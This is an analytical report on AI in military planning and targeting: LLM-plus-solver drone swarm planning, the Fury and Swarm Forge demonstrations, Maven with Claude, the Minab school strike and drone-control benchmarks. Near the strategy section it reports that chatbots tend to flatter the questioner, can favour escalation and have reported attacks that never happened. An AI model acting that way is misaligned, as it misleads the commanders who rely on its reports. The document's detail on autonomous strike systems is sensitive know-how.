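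The model has to turn "Don't push the old drone" into a number, which should come from the battery records. If it guesses 45 minutes instead, the solver will use that limit. For an officer who wanted to save batteries, the solver would then return the 72-minute plan, which is optimal under the guessed limit but keeps drone C in the air for 40 minutes on a battery that lasts 35.

Language models could also help during the mission, but mostly with events that nobody prepared for. If drone B breaks down before take-off, a conventional planner can already remove B from the table and solve the problem again, probably in well under a second. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes earlier autonomous systems as elaborate flowcharts of if-then rules that cannot cope with anything their programmers left out. That description fits scripted missions but not planning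 software in general.

That planner would have much more trouble responding if drone A's camera showed a van hanging over the edge of a broken sea wall. A language model that could see the picture might infer that somebody could be inside, add a task to keep a camera on the van, and give that task priority over the cliffs. The solver could then work out which drone should stay. Programmers could write a rule for vans on broken walls, but not for every event like this.

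### Letting a solver or a rule checker decide

A language model writes a plan one token at a time, which doesn't guarantee that flight times stay within battery limits or that two drones don't cross at the same height. Suppose a plan for eight vehicles has to satisfy 40 conditions, and the model meets each one 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all 40 conditions hold in about 67 per cent of plans (0.99⁴⁰).

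A rule checker, like the one that tests a spoken order before take-off, is a simple way to reduce this problem, because it sends a faulty plan back with the reason. Under the same assumptions, the chance that three attempts in a row fail is below 4 per cent, and if they do, the software can cancel the flight or call the officer. But a checker only tests whether a plan is allowed, and finding the best plan takes a solver. If the batteries are good, all six plans for the coast pass, although the worst takes 47 per cent more flying than the best.

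Engineers can have the language model write the whole plan and use a checker to accept or reject it, or they can have the model write only the goal, tasks and limits and leave the plan to a solver. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs*, a survey by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), lists related designs. In Swarm-GPT, a language model plans for the group and a safety filter checks the result. In TACOS, a language model breaks the job into parts, and a controller that learned by trial and error carries them out.

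Chen and colleagues find that the older approach, with separate stages for mapping, path planning and flight control, was easy to interpret but adapted poorly to changing surroundings. Adding a language model helps the system adapt but makes it somewhat harder to interpret. A solver can prove that no better plan exists for the table it is given, but a language model's explanation of its plan is not such a proof.

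Early failures of language models at planning puzzles are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. These models can easily solve a table of nine numbers, and for a bigger problem they can write and run a solver program. Any guarantee about the plan would still come from the solver. A drone that has lost its link has to rely on a much smaller model, which is more likely to need the solver's check.

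Most evidence for such systems comes from simulation. In the UAV-SwarmAgent missions described earlier, for example, a wasteful search still counted as a success if it found the incident, so the results are weak evidence of the plans' quality.

### Scout AI's Fury

The most prominent test on real hardware comes from the American start-up Scout AI, which published a video in February 2026 of its Fury software directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. Scout AI (2026) says the commander gave Fury a high-level objective, and Fury drew up a plan and submitted it for approval before acting. Fury then gave each vehicle its task in ordinary language.

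According to TechSpot, which cites a report in Wired, the ground vehicle then drove to a set point and released the drones, which searched for the target, an unarmed truck. One drone flew to the truck and destroyed it with an explosive charge. Scout AI says that when one drone identified the truck, Fury redirected the others, and that the mission ended with a damage assessment.

Fury uses models in layers. According to TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and assigned parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. The smaller models sent commands to the existing driving and flight software. Sacra, a company-research service, says the large model can run in a secure cloud or on a computer at the site with no outside connection. None of these accounts specifies which arrangement Scout AI used that day, so the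 video doesn't establish whether Fury would have worked without a link to a data centre.

The sizes are plausible. At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 5 GB of memory and a 100-billion-parameter model about 50 GB, so either would fit on a Jetson Thor. If the larger model used all its parameters for every token, the Thor could generate at most 5.4 tokens a second, and a 300-token plan would take nearly a minute. That is fast enough for planning before a mission but slow when the drones are already in the air.

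People set the objective and approved the plan before any drone had found the truck, so they approved the sequence of actions but not the particular object that the drone hit. TechSpot says the system completed the strike without human intervention in real time, while Scout AI says a human stayed in the loop to supervise. Both statements can be true if someone watched and did not step in. If the area had held two similar trucks, software would have decided which one matched the order.

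Scout AI contrasts Fury with software built on hand-written code and says Fury also enforces limits on timing, priorities and authority across the fleet. The company doesn't explain whether a separate rule checker enforces these limits or the model is only told to respect them. That difference matters more than the number of parameters, because a model that checks its own plan can repeat the mistake it made while planning.

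The planning problem was also fairly easy, with one target and a natural order of steps: drive, launch, search, strike, assess. A conventional program could follow the same sequence. But if the video is representative, nobody had to write the sequence for this mission, and Scout AI's Fury could work out how to command unfamiliar vehicles from their technical documentation. This could save a lot of engineering work in a fleet with vehicles from many manufacturers.

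Neither account names an outside witness or gives the number of attempts the company made. By the formula used for the Carnegie Mellon tests, one success in one trial is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. TechSpot reports that Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development before deployment. *Automating the Kill Chain*, an article in the robotics newsletter It Can Think, predicts that it will be a long time before Fury is much more than a demo video for investors.

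### Swarm Forge, with a person choosing the targets

A month earlier, the Pentagon had tested a group of drones whose software did much less. In this first Swarm Forge experiment, which Breaking Defense dates to 8 January 2026, one leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The defence company Auterion supplied the software.

Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets. Auterion (2026) also says that the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of force, while software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and terminal guidance. The official video is misleading about who chose the targets, because its narrator says that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit".

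| | Fury | Swarm Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | One ground vehicle and several drones | One leader drone and three attack drones |
| What a person decided | The objective, and approval of the plan | The targets, and permission to attack |
| What software decided | Tasks, order and timing, and which object was the target | Routes, formation, spacing and final approach |
| Planning software | A model of more than 100 billion parameters, with smaller ones on the vehicles | Auterion's swarm software, with no language model described |
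| Witnesses | None named | Members of four armed services, according to Auterion |

Auterion's test is better evidence that a group can strike together on command, but it provides no evidence of planning from a loose goal, because the operator had already done the hardest part. Matching three drones to three targets left six possible plans, as in the coastal case. Auterion says the test proved that swarm tactics are "operational, not theoretical", but one demonstration on a military range in Florida is too little evidence for that claim.

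The comparison also weakens a claim made for Fury by Collin Otis, Scout AI's chief technology officer. He said that the US military had waited years for one person to be able to direct many machines and that Fury "finally delivers it", according to Intelligence Community News. Auterion had already put one operator in charge of several drones by more conventional means. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the company demonstrated at least 20 together in late 2025. The company's figure of "hundreds" is the number the design should support, not the number flown.

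### Is swarming in Ukraine overstated?

Steckler quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of the Ukrainian guidance-module maker The Fourth Law, who called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Later that year he told a conference in Lviv that swarms were "totally overhyped", as eNCA's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* reports. Azhnyuk has a commercial reason to say so, since his company specialises in autonomy for individual drones. But the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, who has different interests, gave a similar assessment, telling AFP in a report carried by eNCA that swarms were in the testing phase.

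Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, defines swarming as software that coordinates several drones to strike a target without an operator. *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that software meeting this definition exists but "is not combat proven yet". People also routinely call any large Russian Shahed attack a swarm, which Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) gives as an example of how the word is overused. Hundreds of drones can fly towards one city without coordinating.

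The Ukrainian-American company Swarmer's technology falls between these definitions. Its American chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP in the report on eNCA that the company had used early swarm technology in combat since April 2024. The software either brings several drones to an area, where pilots carry out the attack manually, or has the drones strike targets that operators have selected. Fink said that nobody could yet trust the technology to decide what is a valid target. Swarmer's account of its combat record is therefore compatible with Pavlenko's claim that swarms without operators have not been used in combat.

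Kryzhanivska (2026) interviewed Swarmer in spring 2026 and saw clear progress, but found nobody willing to predict when the technology would fully reach the battlefield (*Drone warfare in Ukraine*).

Better planning would remove only some of the obstacles. Steckler notes that swarms have their own vulnerabilities to electronic warfare, because drones usually have to communicate to coordinate. Fury addresses this by putting a model on each vehicle, so that each can carry on alone. This helps the individual vehicle but can disrupt the group's plan. If two of the harbour's drones lose contact and both see the van on the sea wall, both may stay with it and leave the cliffs unchecked. They need a rule written in ordinary code before take-off, such as "the lower-numbered drone stays".

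### A fair comparison with conventional software

Claims of adaptive planning usually rest on comparisons of a large model with a fixed script or with one pilot per drone. A fairer test would give the same vehicles, maps and missions to three systems: conventional coordination software with a trained operator, a language model that plans alone, and a language model that passes tasks and limits to the conventional software.

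In the combined system, the language model can speed up entering orders, while the solver still does the planning. Suppose an operator takes ten minutes to enter a mission by hand and the solver takes one second to plan it. A language model that drafts the same entries in one minute saves nine minutes. Replacing the solver too could save at most one more second, and would give up its guarantee.

Tests should expose every system to ordinary surprises, such as a failed drone, and to others that its developers haven't seen. Outsiders should choose the surprises and report every run. The results should include the time from order to approved plan, the share of plans that broke a rule, the number of times a person had to step in, and how efficient each plan was compared with the best one. Chen and colleagues list a similar measure for single drones, success weighted by path length, which gives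 half credit to a flight that reaches its goal by a route twice as long as necessary.

A system would need to complete 59 missions without breaking a rule to support a claim that it breaks one in fewer than 5 per cent of missions. Simulation can supply most of these missions cheaply, with a smaller set run on real vehicles to test whether jamming, weather and poor images change the ranking.

The Pentagon's orchestrator contest is the most likely public source of such figures. According to Newsroom America, it evaluated how well software lets operators task, manage and understand vehicles from different manufacturers. A conventional planner with a good map display could compete directly with a language model on those criteria, but readers could compare the two only if the published results identify which software did the planning.

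## What have language models changed in headquarters targeting?

Language models have sped up the reading, searching and drafting that headquarters staff do before a commander approves a target. Older software already found objects in images, put intelligence on one map and recommended weapons, so it is hard to measure what the language models added. Software that gathers information and proposes targets or plans to commanders is called a decision-support system. An error in it can send a missile to the wrong building, even though the system doesn't fly aircraft or fire weapons itself.

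### How Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video automatically, because its drones recorded more than analysts could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The main product is Maven Smart System, a digital map that does a similar job to Ukraine's Delta. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its parts.

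Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher in a desert. A computer-vision model puts a yellow box around the launcher on the user's map, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The map also shows drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. When the user selects the launcher, a recommendation algorithm ranks, by time, distance and fuel, the aircraft that could strike it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without switching programs.

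| Job | What does it |
|---|---|
| Spotting vehicles and buildings in images | Computer vision |
| Putting many kinds of intelligence on one map | Data integration |
| Ranking the aircraft or weapons for a target | A recommendation algorithm |
| Searching documents, summarising them, drafting plans | A language model |
| Approving the strike | A person |

Data integration may have saved the most time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that going from finding a target to striking it once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

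The most striking productivity figure largely predates the language model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks, so Claude can't explain the smaller staff. The comparison may also overstate Maven's performance, because an exercise is easier than a war.

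The vision models made many mistakes in those years. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, told the radio programme Fresh Air (2026) that the models had been trained on pictures of the Middle East and were at first poor at identifying Russian tanks in Ukrainian snow.

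### What Claude does inside Maven

Maven's users access Claude through several Palantir tools. One answers questions about documents they upload, and another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information. A third lets staff who can't program build small functions that use a language model. An analyst might ask for every report on a port since January, a summary of where the reports disagree, and a draft of the file that a lawyer has to read.

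Manson told Fresh Air that Claude can help with "everything short of sign-off" on a target, including planning and matching weapons to targets. In a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but aren't finding the targets. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" but does not directly create targets.

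The difference between a target and a "point of interest" is smaller than it sounds. According to Manson, American officers in Ukraine called the locations they passed to Ukrainian forces "points of interest" so that the decision to target them remained Ukrainian. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told her that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and identify patterns over time. If a language model picks 30 of 3,000 detections for closer review, its choice largely determines which ones people consider, even though the vision models found them all. The Decoder goes further, reporting that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, but this is hard to reconcile with Manson's more detailed account.

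### What does "5,000 targets a day" mean?

The best-known measure of Claude's contribution comes from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps and produced vision models for Maven. Steckler reports the official as saying that staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000.

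CSIS reports what appears to be the same claim as a tenfold increase from computer vision and a further fivefold increase from language models. It traces the claim to an anonymous official in Manson's book, so both accounts probably come from one person, whose agency helped build the system.

Neither account defines a processed target. It could be a detection that an analyst has checked or an approved target with a weapon assigned to it. A headquarters might handle 5,000 checked detections in a day but only a few hundred approved targets with weapons assigned. The accounts also don't report whether the number of staff stayed the same.

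A little arithmetic shows how much the claim implies. If software takes over a share *f* of the work on each target, the same staff can handle at most

1 / (1 − *f*)

times as many targets. A fivefold increase requires software to take over 80 per cent of the remaining work, which is plausible if most of that work is searching and form-filling. But going from 100 to 5,000 is a fiftyfold increase, which requires 98 per cent. By Cukor's estimate, gathering data took up 97 per cent of analysts' time, so automating all of it would allow only a 33-fold increase. If both figures are right and staff numbers haven't changed, each target now gets less human time than analysts once spent on the analysis alone. Both are round numbers from people who believe in the project, so this is a reason to ask about checking time and doesn't prove that anyone cut it.

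### Was processing the limit in Iran?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Manson's totals for the first day and the first ten days, together with Steckler's for the first 38 days, show how the pace changed.

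| Period | Targets the US struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 10 | about 5,000 | about 560 |
| Days 11 to 38 | about 7,000 | about 250 |
| All 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 340 |

The overall average is about a fifteenth of 5,000. Even the first day only reached 1,000, the official's figure for computer vision without Claude, and planners had probably prepared many of that day's targets before the war. If the official's numbers are comparable with strikes, the old rate of fewer than 100 a day would have held the campaign back, but 1,000 a day would have been enough. After the first day, something other than processing probably limited the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and missiles, the time needed for approval, or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

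Air forces also struck at a high pace long before this software existed. A survey that the US Air Force commissioned after the 1991 Gulf War counted roughly 40,000 coalition strikes in 43 days, or more than 900 a day. The comparison is inexact because several strikes could hit the same target and other countries' aircraft took part. Still, the figure shows that a large enough staff could supply targets for a very intense campaign using older methods. Maven's advantage is more likely to be that it needs fewer people and less time.

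Daily totals could miss a benefit from speed. The head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has said that AI cuts some processes from hours or days to seconds. If a mobile launcher drives away after 20 minutes, a headquarters that needs an hour can't hit it. A few dozen strikes on such targets could matter a great deal but would hardly change the daily average.

The Pentagon may get a chance to measure how much Claude contributes to targeting. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS says it is unclear which other companies' models, if any, will become available in Maven. If the same staff prepared similar targets with Claude, with another model and with no model, the differences in time and errors would be much better evidence than one official's estimate.

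### How much time is left for checking?

The US military has not said how many people review targets or how long they take, so these numbers are illustrative. If 20 reviewers each spent 12 hours a day only checking targets, they would have 14,400 minutes a day in total.

| Targets per day | Time per target, one reviewer | Time each, if two people must check separately |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
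| 340 | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5,000 | just under 3 minutes | about 1 minute 26 seconds |

Three minutes is enough to confirm that a picture shows a launcher, but it is probably too short to check when the record was last updated, look for a newer image and read what other agencies have written about the site. If those checks took ten minutes, a headquarters would need about 70 such reviewers to review 5,000 targets a day.

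At the pace of the actual campaign, the same 20 people would have had 42 minutes for each target struck. Faster preparation therefore doesn't have to mean hastier approval. A headquarters can use the time it saves to check each target more thoroughly or to approve more targets. Dataconomy reports that analysts worry Maven's speed leaves little time for thorough verification, but that depends on how the headquarters uses the saved time and how many reviewers it has.

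People had already given up some steps before Claude arrived. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that Maven's developers counted six points in the decision process where a person was involved. Computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). A commander still made the final decision to strike. Manson argues that outsiders can't judge whether the vetting is adequate unless the military discloses how long each decision takes and how many sources support each target.

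### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. As of June 2026, according to Airwars, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm. It had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

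Press reports about the military's inquiry mostly blame old information that nobody corrected. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report from March that investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible, and says that the attack relied on outdated targeting data. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems weren't connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

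*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. According to the investigation, officials involved in an unreleased review named outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike. The headline overstates this, because AI was one of several factors and the Pentagon has not published any such finding.

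Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Claude's role in the strike is unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Because of the investigation, Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked whether AI had a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

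The reported failures look most like failures of data integration, the job Maven is supposed to do best. If the database listed a base where a school now stood, a vision model could correctly detect a building there without exposing the mistake, and a language model could then draft an otherwise flawless file on the base. Manson similarly told Fresh Air that AI can't overcome a wrong label in a database unless somebody also uses it to compare the database with other sources, such as public maps. A language model would be well suited to reading old notes and flagging the ones that contradict a target file, but only if it has access to them.

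Armed forces made the same kind of mistake before AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA said afterwards that its map had been wrong. AI could still make such mistakes more likely if fewer people look at an old record between the database and approval. The public evidence from Minab doesn't show whether that happened.

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination, according to Egypt Independent. Associated Press (2026) found there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran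 school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

### Automation bias

If overreliance on AI did contribute to the strike, the likely mechanism is automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. It leads people to act on a wrong recommendation even when better information is available, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't warn them.

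Laboratory experiments have produced both kinds of error. In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had volunteers monitor a simulated flight, some with the help of a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and were worse at noticing events than those without it. They also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

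The best-known military case comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software. The crews had very little time to decide, but a headquarters planning an attack on a building may have days or months.

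The Australian officer cadets described earlier trusted their software much less, but they could see the person on film for themselves. Staff at a headquarters usually see a target only through the system that proposed it, and they may not learn for months that an earlier target was wrong. They therefore have fewer chances to notice errors and lose trust in the software.

Horowitz told Schneider that automation bias among senior leaders worries him more than unreliable drones do. Soldiers who operate weapons have training, standard procedures and strong incentives to understand when those weapons fail. These safeguards don't necessarily apply to a general or a minister who reads recommendations from a dashboard. Horowitz adds that this risk doesn't depend on whether the software is a language model. But a language model's persuasive fluency could make it worse.

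### Has faster targeting brought success?

AI has arguably changed targeting at headquarters more than it has changed any weapon. Vision-language models on drones are still mostly laboratory projects, while Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike ten times as many targets in a day as it could before, and Stanley calls joining all the targeting steps in one system "revolutionary".

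Steckler accepts that AI made the strikes in Iran faster and more numerous, but concludes that this neither brought strategic success nor changed the nature of how America fights. He compares the campaign with Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of attack sorties proved a poor measure of success. Manson told Hendrix in April, when the count stood at about 12,000 targets, that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims. She cited the former defence secretary Jim Mattis, who had said that targetry is no substitute for strategy.

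These two views are compatible, because one is about how a headquarters works and the other is about what the war achieved. A disappointing war isn't evidence that Maven works badly, since preparing targets doesn't determine the war's aims. The software could still do strategic harm by making it easy to produce more targets, which gives commanders an impressive number to report whether or not the strikes achieve anything.

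Some officers also want AI to help with strategy. Manson says that US Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, is beginning to test whether models can judge if a plan will work. An adviser to Central Command warned her that chatbots tend to agree with the person asking and can favour escalation. She has heard claims that the military's chatbots check leading questions for such biases before answering, but she has not seen them do so. She has also met military users whose chatbots reported attacks that never happened.

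## Can a foundation model fly a drone or drive a vehicle?

A foundation model can choose where a drone should go next, and researchers have flown drones to described landmarks using a small onboard model. In the best-documented tests, ordinary flight software still kept the drone in the air. Drone racing suggests that expert flying doesn't need a general-purpose model. Off-road driving may benefit more, because much of the difficulty is judging the ground.

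### Why flying is divided into layers

A quadrotor doesn't right itself when a gust tips it. Its innermost control loop measures how fast the drone is turning, compares that with the turn it should be making, and speeds up some rotors and slows others. Many autopilots calculate the correction *u* from the error *e* with a formula of this kind:

*u* = *K*ₚ *e* + *K*ᵢ ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*d d*e*/d*t*

The first term reacts to the present error. The second builds up when an error persists, as it does in a steady wind. The third reacts to how fast the error is changing, which stops the drone from swinging back too far. Engineers tune the three constants for each type of drone, and a very small processor can calculate the sum.

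The control loop has to run many times a second. If a gust tilts the drone at 100 degrees a second and the loop makes 200 corrections a second, the drone tilts half a degree in the 5 milliseconds between corrections. With only one correction a second, it would be on its side before the first correction arrived.

Slower software above this loop compares the drone's position with a planned path and sets a new target speed or tilt, typically tens of times a second. The goal at the top may change only every few seconds. When the harbour drone finds the rowing boat, for example, its goal changes from "follow this strip" to "hover here". Each layer keeps following its last instruction until a new one arrives, so a slow model can set goals for a machine that needs hundreds of corrections a second.

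Researchers who study language-guided flight rely on existing autopilots for the fast layers of control. *VLM-MPPI* (2026) leaves control of the drone's tilt to Betaflight, a standard flight controller, and *VLN on the Fly* (2026) uses a Pixhawk. A foundation model would change this part of actuation only if it could stabilize a drone better or more cheaply than these controllers do.

### How a VLA produces movement

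*Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use a vision-language model (VLM) to produce movement.

The model can output *actions as tokens*. Engineers divide each quantity, such as forward speed, into steps and give every step a token, which the model outputs like a word. With 256 steps between 2 metres a second backwards and 2 forwards, each step is about 1.6 centimetres a second, which is fine enough for most flying. The drawback is time, because a command with four values (forward, sideways, up and turn) takes four tokens, and ten future commands take 40. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.032 seconds per token for a 2-billion-parameter model on a Jetson Orin NX and 0.062 for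 a 4-billion one, after heavy optimisation. At those rates, 40 tokens take 1.3 to 2.5 seconds.

A *separate action head* is a smaller network that reads the large model's internal state and produces all the numbers together. Many action heads start with random numbers and refine them into a smooth movement. *VLA-AN* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this randomness can raise the risk of collision in confined spaces. *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also lists hybrid designs.

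In the remaining design, *a slow model guides a fast one*. The large model chooses a goal, such as a point to the right of a tree, and a small network or a conventional planner works out the movement. Sa and colleagues consider this division the most promising for real-world use. However, Chen and colleagues note that a drone given waypoints may take a less efficient path and not use its full agility. They add that direct speed commands allow finer manoeuvres but make long journeys harder to plan.

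### How much delay can a batch of actions hide?

Most recent VLAs send a batch of future actions, called an action chunk, so that the robot can keep moving while the model works on the next one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-Flow++*, use batches of ten waypoints spaced a fifth of a second apart, which cover 2 seconds of flight. Their model runs on a ground station, and by the time its answer reaches the drone, the first waypoints are out of date. The drone therefore skips

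*m* = *δ* × *f*

waypoints, where *δ* is the delay in seconds and *f* is the number of waypoints per second, but always keeps at least the last one.

Suppose the delay is 0.8 seconds, as *AeroAct* (2026) reports for a model on a remote server. The drone skips the first four waypoints and flies the other six, which last until 2 seconds after the camera took the picture. If it sends a new picture as soon as the first answer arrives, the second answer comes at 1.6 seconds, before the waypoints run out. To keep the drone flying continuously, a batch must last at least twice as long as the delay, so a 2-second batch works with a delay of up to 1 second. A VLM that takes 5.7 seconds would need a batch lasting 11.4 seconds, or 57 waypoints.

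This hides the pause, but just before the second answer arrives, the drone is still acting on a picture from 1.6 seconds ago. A faster component therefore has to track anything that moves.

### What has worked in real flight

*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest real-world test of a VLA on a drone. The model has 1 billion parameters and runs on a Jetson Orin NX carried by a commercial DJI quadrotor. It produces 12 waypoints ten times a second, and a path tracker turns them into speed commands for DJI's own flight controller. The instructions named one or two landmarks, such as a white building with rooftop tanks, and the drone had to reach them in order.

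The model succeeded in 160 of 300 flights, or 53 per cent, at ten sites on campuses and in factories, parks and urban areas. The researchers had trained it entirely in simulation, and it did no worse at the eight sites missing from its training data than at the other two. Most failures came from flying towards the wrong landmark or turning too far. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has more trouble telling similar buildings apart than producing movement. The test was lenient in some respects. The drone flew at a constant height, and a human observer counted a flight as successful if the drone had followed the instructions and the landmark appeared near the centre or lower centre of the last picture.

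Wu and colleagues gave their VLM a smaller role. It chooses a position and a heading, or draws a box around the target, and a conventional planner with no learned parts flies the drone there, updating its commands more than 200 times a second. The system completed 91 of 101 real tasks with all computing on board, and none of the failures involved a collision. In a separate test, a person stepped into the drone's path, and the drone flew around them and finished the task in 17 of 20 attempts. Failures typically involved understanding or seeing the target, as when the model couldn't pick out the fifth tree in a row or a spoon in a kitchen.

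The 90 and 53 per cent success rates don't show which design is better, because the tasks, places and rules for success differed. Wu and colleagues compared the designs directly in a simulator, where their system succeeded 93 per cent of the time and three end-to-end VLAs succeeded 26 to 40 per cent of the time. But their model also had much more elaborate training, so the gap reflects both design and training. The training seems to have mattered a lot, because three general models, including Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded only 29 to 43 per cent of the time when they chose goals for the same planner.

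Smaller tests point the same way. *VLN on the Fly* succeeded in 13 of 15 indoor flights, using a 2-billion-parameter model that took 0.79 seconds to respond while the planner kept the drone moving. The drone got its position from an external motion-capture system, which no battlefield has. *OnFly* (2026) demonstrated four tasks with everything on board, including following a pedestrian and flying up to a second-floor platform. The model in *UAV-Flow++* reached 93 per cent, but in simulation.

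The flights with known speeds were also slow. *VLM-MPPI* averaged about 0.35 metres a second in a confined space, a speed its developers chose for safety. At that speed a drone would take about 48 minutes to fly a kilometre, compared with 50 seconds at 20 metres a second.

### DroneCATS: ten models at the controls

Each of those systems pairs one trained model with purpose-built software. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well different VLMs fly when they make all the decisions. Its benchmark, DroneCATS, is named after commanding, approaching, tracking and searching. The benchmark is mostly simulated, with some flights on small indoor drones.

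At each step, a model receives one camera picture, the instruction and its last five actions. It can fly towards a point in the picture, turn on the spot, pause for further reasoning, or signal that it has arrived. To fly, it gives the point and a distance. Conventional software converts these into movement, so even here the model doesn't control the motors.

In the *approach* task, the target is visible and still. In *search*, it is still but starts behind the drone. *Track* is *approach* with a moving target, and *search and track* is *search* with a moving target. A flight succeeds if the model declares that it has arrived while the target is in view and within 5 metres outdoors, or 2.5 metres indoors. Each model made 160 simulated flights with a single drone.

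| Model | Seconds per answer | Track | Search and track | Approach | Search | Came close enough | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 | 55% | 47.5% | 87.5% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 | 70% | 50% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 65% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 62.5% | 65% | 55% | 37.5% | 71.2% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 40% | 40% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
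| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 25% | 27.5% | 60% | 45% | 40.6% | 39.4% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, further trained | 0.6 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 35% | 35% | 32.5% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 | 32.5% | 5% | 32.5% | 15% | 63.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0 | 7.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% | 0% |

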